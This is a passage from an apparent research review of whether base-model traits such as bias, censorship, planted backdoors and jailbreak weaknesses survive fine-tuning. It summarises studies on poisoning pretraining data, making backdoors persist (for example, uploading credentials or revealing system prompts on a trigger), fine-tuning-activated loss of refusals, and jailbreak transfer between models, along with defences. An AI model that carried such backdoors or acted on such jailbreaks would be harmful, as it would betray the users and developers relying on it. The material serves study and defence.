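*Bias after Prompting* (2025) concludes that earlier work had not shown significant bias transfer from pretrained models during fine-tuning. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* similarly describes a limited effect in masked language models such as RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. These summaries seem to conflict with the results for OLMo and T5, but the studies tested quite different situations.

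A labelled dataset for occupation prediction contains correct answers to the same kind of question the model is later tested on. RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of thousands of these examples, and because its final classification layer was new, it had to learn from them how to choose a label. Instruction data mostly train a model to carry out requests, and probably include few examples of how to choose a budget after someone has mentioned an irrelevant number. The instruction-tuned model also keeps the base model's ability to produce text, including whatever habits come with it.

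The amount and content of the relevant data may therefore matter more than the type of model. RoBERTa itself behaved in both ways, depending on whether the fine-tuning comments mentioned identity terms. Even a classifier without pretraining learned much of the same bias from comments that mentioned them. RoBERTa relied on what it had learned in pretraining when the comments didn't include these terms.

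How researchers measure bias also affects the answer. Steed and colleagues compared the base model's preference for certain pronouns in short template sentences with the fine-tuned classifier's error rates. A weak relationship between the two could mean that little bias transferred, or that the tests measured different things. They tried to reduce this problem by choosing measures of the base model's bias that track real occupation statistics. *Bias after Prompting* describes a 2022 study that attributed the apparent lack of transfer to mismatched measures and noisy datasets. *Bias after Prompting* itself uses the same measures before and after adaptation, and finds that biases can carry over when developers adapt a model with prompts. Itzhak and colleagues avoided the mismatch by giving every model the same tests.

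How much of the base model's bias a product keeps depends largely on whether the company's fine-tuning data cover the decision the product is used to make. If a company fine-tunes a chat model on business letters and then uses it to rank job applicants, the ranking may reflect the base model's biases. If it instead fine-tunes the model on thousands of its own past hiring decisions, the product's biases will depend more on those records.

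This is a rough guide, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the data do not cover. For example, models can lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning. In the image experiments, biases that the new data did not address also weakened when every layer could change.

### Political slant and censorship

A company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model, such as Qwen, may worry that its product will inherit political censorship or a political slant. None of the experiments above measured this. The results on anchoring and gender bias can't show whether it happens, but they suggest that it depends on how the behaviour got into the base model.

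If a developer trained a chat model to refuse questions on certain political topics, further fine-tuning might weaken those refusals, as it often weakens safety refusals. If the developer removed accounts of an event from the pretraining data, models built on it would lack those facts, and training them to answer more freely would not supply them. A slant could also come from the balance of the pretraining text, without deliberate censorship. Such a slant would be more like the latent biases in OLMo and T5, and fine-tuning on unrelated business data might leave much of it in place.

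Attempts to train out censorship therefore need separate measurements of how often the model answers and whether its answers are accurate and balanced. A derivative could stop refusing but still repeat a one-sided account.

Researchers could adapt the crossed design for this purpose. They would ask political questions in more than one language, testing raw and chat-tuned versions of Chinese and non-Chinese base models. A difference between the raw models would suggest that the cause was pretraining, and a difference only between the chat-tuned versions would suggest that it was later training.

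### Knowledge missing from the base

The limited reach of fine-tuning can also be useful, because if a base model never learned something dangerous, its derivatives may not know it either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 550 billion tokens, and varied only which documents they filtered out.

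The filter first searched every document for terms from a list. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It sharply reduced the models' knowledge of the target topics, with no noticeable loss of knowledge about unrelated ones.

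O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal signals on chosen topics. The two methods worked about equally well at first. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics did not rise. Filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on those topics over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards often fail within a few hundred.

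This is cleaner evidence about pretraining data than the comparison between OLMo and T5, because every model had the same architecture. It fits the idea that fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that a safeguard has only suppressed. If the base model never learned the material, fine-tuning has to teach it from scratch.

The researchers mostly used multiple-choice questions to test factual knowledge, and did not test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, so they removed questions that models could guess without reading them. The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

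Filtering may also work less well for biases than for facts. Documents about a virus are fairly easy to find and remove, but a tendency such as anchoring could come from small patterns spread across much of the corpus. Removing all of them might leave little to train on. Adding text to counter an unwanted trait isn't straightforward either. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the dangerous topics, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on those documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by teaching them shortcuts.

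Filtering pretraining data is useful to a base model's developer, who can't control what other companies do with the released weights. But like any gap in that data, it could make two medical products built on the model fail on the same legitimate questions about viruses.

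## Do backdoors survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might work normally but send the user's passwords to the attacker when a project's files include a particular comment. Ordinary tests usually miss the behaviour because they rarely include the trigger.

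Backdoors are the clearest case for the view that a base model's traits survive fine-tuning. A company's fine-tuning data can overwrite a bias if they cover the same decisions, but they almost certainly don't contain an attacker's trigger, so no training example directly penalises the planted behaviour. By the first-order argument, the behaviour should survive unless it depends on weights that the company's fine-tuning also changes.

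Such overlap is common, and it can weaken a backdoor even if the fine-tuning data contains no examples of the trigger. Suppose a model takes the malicious action with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a weight of −4 for the ordinary context, plus a weight of 8 if the trigger is present. The probability is then about 2% without the trigger and 98% with it. Clean training teaches the model to act normally in this context, which might lower the context weight to −8. The backdoor would then work half the time, even though the trigger's weight is still 8. If the context weight fell to −11, it would work about 5% of the time.

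The same example suggests why part of a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Once the context weight reaches −8, the model takes the malicious action on only 0.03% of clean inputs, so further training on the same data has almost no errors left to correct. A stronger backdoor also lasts longer. With a trigger weight of 16, the backdoor would still work more than 99% of the time at a context weight of −11.

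### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

Early backdoor research used image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned a classifier's training data so that it gave the attacker's answer on images with a trigger and behaved normally on the rest. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) instead altered the weights of pretrained language models. In *Watch Your Steps* (2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues list that study among attempts to make a backdoor survive the victim's fine-tuning.

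*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoored chat models, some of which wrote insecure code when a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived later safety training, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls this a key limitation because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access to a model at that stage.

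Later studies test more realistic attacks, in which the attacker poisons a base model's training text, tampers with a model and then releases it, or prepares a model so that a customer's own fine-tuning brings out the harmful behaviour.

### Poisoned pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each one into a chat model with instruction tuning and preference optimization. They tried four attacks:

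- **Gibberish on demand.** With the trigger in the prompt, the finished chat models produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses. Without it, they were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models on the same measure.
- **Leaking the prompt.** The trigger made models repeat private text from their input, and this behaviour also survived.
- **False or slanted beliefs.** Models learned to prefer one product over another or to state a factual error. This attack has no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the topic, and it survived too.
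- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger was supposed to make models comply with harmful requests. This attack did not survive.

The jailbreak may have failed because the later training opposed it most directly. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their poisoned documents from a public dataset of conversations, and used safe answers from the same dataset for the safety training. That training therefore taught the model to refuse very similar requests, though without the trigger. Nothing in the later training was as similar to the attack that made the model answer with gibberish.

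A share of 0.1% is a lot of text for an attacker to plant in a large corpus. The gibberish attack survived at 0.001%, or about a million tokens in these experiments. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting such a backdoor takes even less text, and that the amount barely depends on model size. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, or about 420,000 tokens, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

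Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training. They did study a different backdoor, which switches the model's language from English to German, in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. They had implanted the backdoor in three ways, and all three versions initially worked almost every time but faded at different speeds. One version faded faster than another at first but later was the stronger of the two, so an early measurement may not predict how much of a backdoor will remain.

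To reach a product, a backdoor from pretraining has to survive the base developer's chat training and then the customer's fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested only the chat training. They showed that some poison can reach a released chat model, but not how much of it reaches the products that other companies build from that model.

### Tampered models

An attacker who releases a model avoids the first of those stages and can check that the backdoor works before anyone downloads it. In several recent studies, researchers fine-tune backdoored models on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would.

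In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When the trigger appeared in a task description or in code the model read, it tried to upload a file of credentials. The researchers then trained each model for 3,000 updates on examples of successful bug fixes, followed by 150 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded working fixes.

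In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models that classify text as positive or negative. A trigger made the model decline to answer. They then fine-tuned the model in two rounds, one on clean examples of the same task and one on mathematics and programming.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input, rather than a particular word, as the backdoor's trigger. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

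In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. An everyday object in the camera's view triggered the backdoor. The researchers tested whether backdoors planted with their method, INFUSE, and an earlier one, BadVLA, survived clean fine-tuning on tasks in the LIBERO simulator.

In the table, two figures in the last column give the success rate after each of two stages of later training.

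| Attack | Model | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary backdoors** | | | | |
| Zhan and colleagues, basic version | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Bug fixing, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 8%, then 7% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Same | 100% | 20%, then 20% |
| Same | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Same | 100% | 7%, then 8% |
| BadNets-style, tested by Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Same task, then mathematics and code | 46% | 0%, then 0% |
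| Same | Llama 3.2 1B | Same | 87% | 4%, then 2% |
| MetaBackdoor, Wen and colleagues | Chat model | News classification | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| BadVLA, tested by Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA 7B (robot) | Clean robot tasks | Much higher | 31.7% |
| **Backdoors designed to last** | | | | |
| PersistBD, Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Bug fixing, then reinforcement learning | 100% before refinement | 21%, then 22% |
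| Same | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Same | 100% before refinement | 74%, then 76% |
| Same | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Same | 100% before refinement | 37%, then 36% |
| P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Same task, then mathematics and code | 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| Same | Llama 3.2 1B | Same | 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| INFUSE, Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA 7B (robot) | Clean robot tasks | High | 95.3% |

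Each study defines a successful attack differently, so success rates are comparable only within a study. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model issues the exact malicious command. Zhou and colleagues mainly measure how often the robot fails its task when the trigger is present, and they lower the score if the attack also harms normal performance. By their measure, an attack that only makes the robot freeze would count as a success.

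Fine-tuning usually removes most of an ordinary backdoor's effect. The clearest exception is the smallest model Cui and colleagues tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, where a BadNets-style backdoor still worked 70% of the time after clean training on the same task. They also tested BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. Its backdoors hardly faded in the two larger models, but they had worked only about half the time to begin with. A clean model might give the target answer about as often if that answer was one of the two sentiment labels.

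A model's size doesn't clearly predict whether a backdoor will survive fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors more persistent in larger models, but Zhan and colleagues' basic backdoor survived best in the middle of three model sizes. Their largest model also comes from a newer Qwen generation with a different design, so the difference in survival may not be due to size alone.

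Even a weakened backdoor can matter to a company that relies on ordinary tests, because those tests can miss it. After the news training, the MetaBackdoor model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model built from a clean base. In Zhan and colleagues' main experiments, the malicious command never appeared on the 100 clean inputs they checked at each stage of reinforcement learning. Comparing two products on everyday traffic would therefore not reveal a shared backdoor.

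MetaBackdoor is also an exception to the premise that clean data lack the trigger, because its trigger is input length and ordinary data can include long inputs with normal answers. Wen and colleagues tested how much such examples interfere by adding 100 of them to the data that planted the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but stayed at 95% when it was any length above a threshold. Some triggers can therefore survive some contradicting examples, at least when the model trains on them alongside the attacker's examples.

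### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

In the study by Zhan and colleagues, nearly all the loss in the backdoor's success rate occurred during the bug-fixing stage. Reinforcement learning then changed the rate by no more than two percentage points in any of the six models in the table. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, success rose during reinforcement learning from 6% to 12% in the basic 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% in the strengthened 7-billion-parameter model. Each test had only 100 inputs, and the rise did not occur in every model. The researchers say they have not resolved what caused it or whether it can be reproduced.

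Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor simply because it changed the weights less. It ran for 150 updates, compared with 3,000 in the earlier stage, and its peak learning rate was a hundredth as large. A longer or more aggressive run might remove more of the backdoor. The result still matters for companies that use a similarly light final stage, because a model can improve at its tasks and keep the backdoor. The basic 7-billion-parameter model improved from 6.7% to 9.0% on a set of programming tasks, while the backdoor still worked on 20% of triggered inputs.

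### What makes a backdoor last

Zhan and colleagues identify two properties that help a backdoor survive. One is its strength, meaning how confidently the released model produces the malicious output when it sees the trigger. The other is whether clean training happens to push the weights in a direction that helps or harms the backdoor, which they measure as

C = (G_b · G_c) / ‖G_b‖.

Here G_b and G_c are the gradients of the loss on the backdoor and on clean data. A small step of clean training strengthens the backdoor if C is positive and weakens it if C is negative. In the basic 7-billion-parameter model, C was −0.079, so clean training worked against the backdoor from the start, even though the data never contained the trigger. The PersistBD method raised C to +0.016 and also made the backdoor stronger.

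To study strength separately, the researchers compared versions of the backdoor with values of C close to zero. After fine-tuning, the weakest versions worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. However, C describes only the first step of training.

P-Trojan relies on a similar idea. Cui and colleagues choose a trigger that makes the backdoor and the clean task call for similar changes to the model. At the model's last layer, the cosine similarity between the gradients for the two tasks was 0.20 with an ordinary trigger and 0.60 with theirs. INFUSE instead places the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the vision and language components of a robot model 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. Text-only models have no comparable component to absorb most of the change, so this advantage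 may not fully apply to them.

### Results that depend on the test

The researchers who propose an attack also choose the fine-tuning it has to survive. P-Trojan's survival rate was 100% when the second round of training included clean examples of the original sentiment task. Developers often replay old data like this to keep a model from forgetting, but here it also helped preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the sentiment examples out, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. Freezing part of the model kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but few developers would accept that setting because the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems.

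P-Trojan helped much less in an independent test than its original results suggest. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, it worked 52% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the basic backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan's trigger with PersistBD gave 100%.

The basic backdoor's survival rate is 40% in that comparison but 20% in the table, although the model and training procedure are the same. The higher figure comes from an earlier split of the data, in which the attacker's and the developer's examples partly overlapped. The gap was wider in the 3-billion-parameter model, at 49% with the earlier split and 8% with the later one. A survival rate from one study is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a company with different data.

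According to Zhou and colleagues, BadVLA's designers assumed that the attacker could influence the customer's fine-tuning, but its 31.7% success rate comes from a comparison that removed that advantage. INFUSE also outperformed BadVLA outside LIBERO, succeeding 91.7% of the time against 39.4% in a second simulator and 79.8% against 36.6% on a real robot arm.

Finally, some of these backdoors damage the model in ways a buyer might notice. Planting the basic backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter coding model cut its success on programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. A company that compared the tampered copy with the original developer's published results would have reason to reject it, but there would be no original to compare it with if the attacker had presented the model as new.

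### Fine-tuning as the trigger

Gloaguen and colleagues showed that a customer's fine-tuning can itself activate harmful behaviour that an attacker planted in the model. Before releasing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a customer's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that it behaves normally until it is fine-tuned and badly afterwards. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the customer will use, or to supply a trigger later.

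In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was to stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers fine-tuned tampered and ordinary versions of two small Llama chat models on four harmless datasets and measured how often each complied with such requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
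| Llama 3.2 1B, tampered | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tampered | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered models looked the same as the ordinary ones on a safety test. Afterwards, a company that noticed its model refusing fewer harmful requests might not suspect an attack, because fine-tuning on harmless data often has the same effect. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on programming data and 42.7% afterwards. To check for an attack, the company would have to fine-tune a trusted model on the same data and compare the results.

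The behaviour doesn't always appear. In another experiment, the tampered models were supposed to start mentioning a brand name in their answers. After training on mathematics, Phi-2 did so in 65.3% of responses and the 1-billion-parameter Llama in 27.5%. After training on general instructions, both rates stayed below 1%, because the models learned directly from those data to answer without mentioning the brand.

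A dormant behaviour of this kind reverses the usual effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor, because the customer's training activates the flaw. Products with different purposes can acquire it from the same base. How strongly they show it depends on their data, so they may not fail on exactly the same requests. The experiments covered models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The tampering lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 68.5% to 56.4% before any customer had fine-tuned it.

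### Detecting and removing backdoors

The simplest defence is more clean training, but how well it works depends on the data. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their basic 7-billion-parameter model on the same examples for another 3,100 updates, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting from a model saved near the end of that run, further training on the same examples left the rate at 16%, while training on new examples reduced it to 2%. We would expect this if the model had little left to learn from the old examples. But the new examples also came from failed attempts at bug fixing, and the run that used them was longer, so their being new may not be the only reason. The researchers did not establish whether the model remained equally useful.

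A company can also screen inputs while the product is running. Cui and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger, but also flagged 10% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million inputs would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The detector might still be useful for choosing which inputs get a second, slower check, but not for blocking inputs outright.

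Screening works less well when the trigger isn't a piece of text. Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences on MetaBackdoor. The first deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting, the attack still worked 90.5% of the time, and the small drop in its success rate came only from shortening the inputs. The second searches the model for suspicious target outputs and didn't flag the backdoored models. The third mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually stable. It worked when the added text made the input long enough to activate the backdoor, but gave almost no signal when the original input was short.

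Despite these failures, a tester who suspected a length trigger could detect the backdoor by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in its behaviour. But the tester would have to think of that kind of trigger first.

Scanning a shared base once would take less work than scanning every product built on it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *Patronus* for this purpose. They argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations, so a detector calibrated on the base's outputs may fail on a derivative. The trigger words, however, stay the same in every derivative, so Patronus searches the base for words that have an abnormal effect when added to a text.

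In a backdoored model, a trigger tends to give very different texts almost the same internal representation. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with BERT, an early pretrained language model:

| Similarity between representations (1 = same direction) | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Two different texts, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |

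Once the search has found the likely triggers, the defender can block inputs that contain them and retrain the base model to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues report that Patronus found at least 98.3% of backdoors in tests on 15 pretrained models and nine tasks, and that cleaning reduced attack success to about the level of an unpoisoned model. Cleaning the base model doesn't repair products already built from it, because the companies that built them have their own copies of the weights, but those companies could still use the list of triggers to filter inputs.

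A clean result from such a scan doesn't rule out every backdoor. Patronus searches a vocabulary of 7,000 words for those that sharply change the model's internal representation of a text. That search doesn't cover triggers such as an input's length or an object in a camera image. It might also miss a backdoor that changes the model's answers without making the representations of triggered texts cluster tightly. The defender also needs full access to the weights, which many commercial developers don't give.

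Scans for dormant behaviour can't rely on finding a trigger in the input, because there may not be one. Testers could instead fine-tune several copies of the base model on different public datasets and test each copy for safety. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, fine-tuning on any of the four datasets would have exposed the loss of refusals, but fine-tuning on the general instructions alone would have missed the advertising. A single trial run is therefore not enough, and testers would also have to know which unwanted behaviours to look for.

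## Do attacks found on the base work on its derivatives?

If a base model's weights are public, an attacker can run an automated search on their own copy, trying many inputs and keeping those that work as jailbreaks. The attacker can then send those inputs to a company's fine-tuned version, even if the company keeps that version's weights secret. An honest developer's model can have this weakness too, because nobody has to plant it.

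The share of attack inputs that also work on the derivative depends on how the attacker searches for them, how much the company changes the base model, and whether the input is text or an image. A low share could mean either that fine-tuning removed the weakness or that the search is bad at finding inputs that survive fine-tuning.

### From a chat model to its fine-tuned versions

Tan and colleagues tested eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. For each of 100 harmful requests, they searched for an input that would make the base model comply, then tried it on the derivatives. A separate language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

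The fine-tuning was light, with only one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate, though every weight could change. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, but that doesn't explain the results, because without an attack the derivatives still complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

The success rates in the table are averages over each base's five derivatives. The second column gives the rate for a standard search with full access to the derivative itself.

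| Base model | Standard search on the derivative | Standard search on the base | Search on the base, aimed at transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
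| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

With the standard search, attackers who had only the base model succeeded between a third and just over half as often as attackers who had the derivative. The search designed for transfer succeeded more often than the standard search did with full access to the derivative.

The last two columns count an input only if it worked on both the base and the derivative. They therefore depend on how easily the search breaks the base and on what share of the successful inputs still work after fine-tuning. The standard search broke Llama 2 7B on 45% of requests. If the table counts those same inputs, 54% of them (24.4/45) also worked on the average derivative. Across the eight bases, this share ranges from 36% to 56% for the standard search and from 67% to 89% for the search aimed at transfer.

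For Llama 2 7B, the better search raised the success rate on the base from 45% to 87%. It also raised the share of those successful attacks that carried over, from 54% to 80%. If only the success rate on the base had improved, the rate in the table would have been about 47% instead of 69.6%.

For each target, Tan and colleagues gave the better search four other derivatives of the same base as well as the base itself, so that it could favour inputs likely to keep working after fine-tuning. Using fewer derivatives worked nearly as well. Against one Llama 2 7B derivative, the success rate was 59% with one other derivative, 65% with two and 67% with three. The other derivatives didn't have to resemble the target either. Against a programming model, the search did about as well without another programming model among them (76%) as with one (72%).

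Some of what makes an input also work on a derivative can be detected in the base model. A simple classifier using the internal state of Llama 2 7B predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an input would also work on a derivative the classifier was not trained on. This held even when that derivative specialised in mathematics and the ones used for training did not.

Some successful attacks gave the attacker nothing useful. Two people read 50 of the successful answers from a Llama 2 7B derivative and found that 37 contained specific harmful content, while 13 were vague or incomplete. If that sample is typical, counting only usable answers would lower the attack success rate for this derivative from 69% to about 51%.

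### Whether the same inputs break every derivative

Even with a high transfer rate, each derivative might keep a different part of the base's weaknesses. The published figures put only loose limits on how much the derivatives' failures overlap. Inputs from the standard search on Llama 2 7B worked for 26 of the 100 requests on the derivative trained on Alpaca, and for 27 on one trained on programming tasks. If all of these came from the 45 inputs that broke the base, between 8 (26 + 27 − 45) and 26 inputs broke both derivatives. If the derivatives failed independently across the 100 requests, about 7 would break both. The error correlation on these inputs could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.97.

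If chance alone decided which of the 45 inputs still worked on each derivative, about 16 would work on both, giving a correlation of about 0.44. That correlation would arise only because both derivatives inherited weaknesses from the same set. The same calculation isn't possible for the search aimed at transfer, because it produced separate inputs for each target.

Tan and colleagues also ran their search on one Llama 2 7B derivative at a time and tried the inputs it found on the others. They describe the transfer as moderate but consistent. An attacker with access to one company's model could therefore use it to find inputs that work against another company's product built on the same base, even without access to the base itself.

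### LoRA, preference training and compression

Transfer did not depend on the type of fine-tuning. The next table gives the range across the eight bases for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, with attacks found by the search aimed at transfer.

| How the derivative was made | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62% | 83% |
| LoRA | 66% | 85% |
| Full fine-tuning, then RLHF | 54% | 76% |
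| Full fine-tuning, then 8-bit compression | 62% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit compression | 57% | 82% |

Only RLHF lowered the rate for every base, by 5 to 13 percentage points. All eight bases had already received preference training or reinforcement learning before release, so another round may have had less to correct. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made little difference, even though the adapters had only about 0.06% as many trainable parameters as the model. We would expect this if such light full fine-tuning also left most of the relevant behaviour unchanged.

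The rate also stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for one Llama 2 7B derivative. It was 65% when they fine-tuned the same base on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

The main experiments used small models, but a further test covered models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. Rates were 56–64% for derivatives of Llama 2 70B and 52–58% for those of Llama 3 70B, lower than for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The researchers had the resources only for LoRA at that size, so full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model remains untested.

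These results may not apply to current commercial products. The newest of the eight main base models came out in 2024. A company might also train its derivative for much longer on private data, and many products screen inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, which the main tests did not include.

### Unrelated bases and universal suffixes

Inputs found on one base often work on derivatives of unrelated bases too, which suggests that inheritance from the base isn't the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues tried inputs from each base on derivatives of the other seven. A derivative's own base was usually the best source, but many unrelated pairs had transfer rates above 60%. Llama 3 8B and the two Qwen models were particularly good sources. Llama 2 13B was the worst, averaging about 37% on derivatives of other bases.

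Knowing the right base therefore helps an attacker, but sometimes only a little. A company that hides which base it used, or switches to a less popular one, would still be vulnerable to many of the same inputs.

Searching on the derivative's own base matters more when the search is weaker. The researchers also ran the standard search on Llama 2 7B and another chat model, Vicuna, at the same time. The resulting inputs worked on 40.2% of requests to derivatives of Llama 2 7B, but on 0.6% to 21.8% of requests to derivatives of the other bases. The 0.6% was for derivatives of Llama 2 13B, which belongs to the same family but has its own weights. This may be because a weak search mostly finds inputs that exploit the quirks of one set of weights, while a stronger one finds weaknesses that many models share.

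This difference bears on an older dispute about *jailbreak suffixes*, strings of text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A suffix is universal if it works for many requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one used to find it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported universal suffixes, found on open models, that transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Meade, Patel and Reddy challenged this in 2024 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, cite that paper as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with preference optimization or heavy safety training.

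The results from Tan and colleagues support both sides. Inputs from a standard search mostly failed on unrelated models, as the critics would expect. But a better search produced inputs that often worked on them, even though all of these models had safety training. The earlier inputs therefore failed partly because of the search method, so their failure doesn't show that unrelated models have separate weaknesses.

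### Similar internal representations

Angell and colleagues propose that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input internally, which would explain why only some pairs of models share weaknesses. Two models that represent inputs similarly should then be open to the same jailbreaks, whether or not they derive from the same base model.

To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal state at the end of each one. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G_A is the full set of such pairs for model A, and G_B is the set for model B, the similarity is

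|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|.

If 60 of each instruction's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. The measure compares only which instructions lie close together, so it works even when two models store their internal states in different forms.

They then tested 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 known jailbreaks, collecting ten answers to each. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Predictions were never poor for very similar models, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

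This correlation may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured similarity at the depth that predicted transfer best, 80% of the way through each model. The study also does not directly test products that other companies fine-tuned, since all 20 models were the developers' own releases.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Angell and colleagues trained a student model from one family on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. The student was not trained on any of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per instruction to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

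Training a comparison student on a third model's answers would help show whether the gain depends on imitating that particular teacher. If it does, products with different bases can come to share weaknesses through their training data. Many companies fine-tune on datasets that a popular chat model wrote, such as Alpaca. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden preferences passed most reliably between copies of one base, but here the student and teacher came from different families.

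The similarity account also fits both main results from Tan and colleagues. Light fine-tuning probably leaves a derivative's representations close to those of its base, which would make the base the best source of attacks. Unrelated models that represent language in similar ways would also be good sources.

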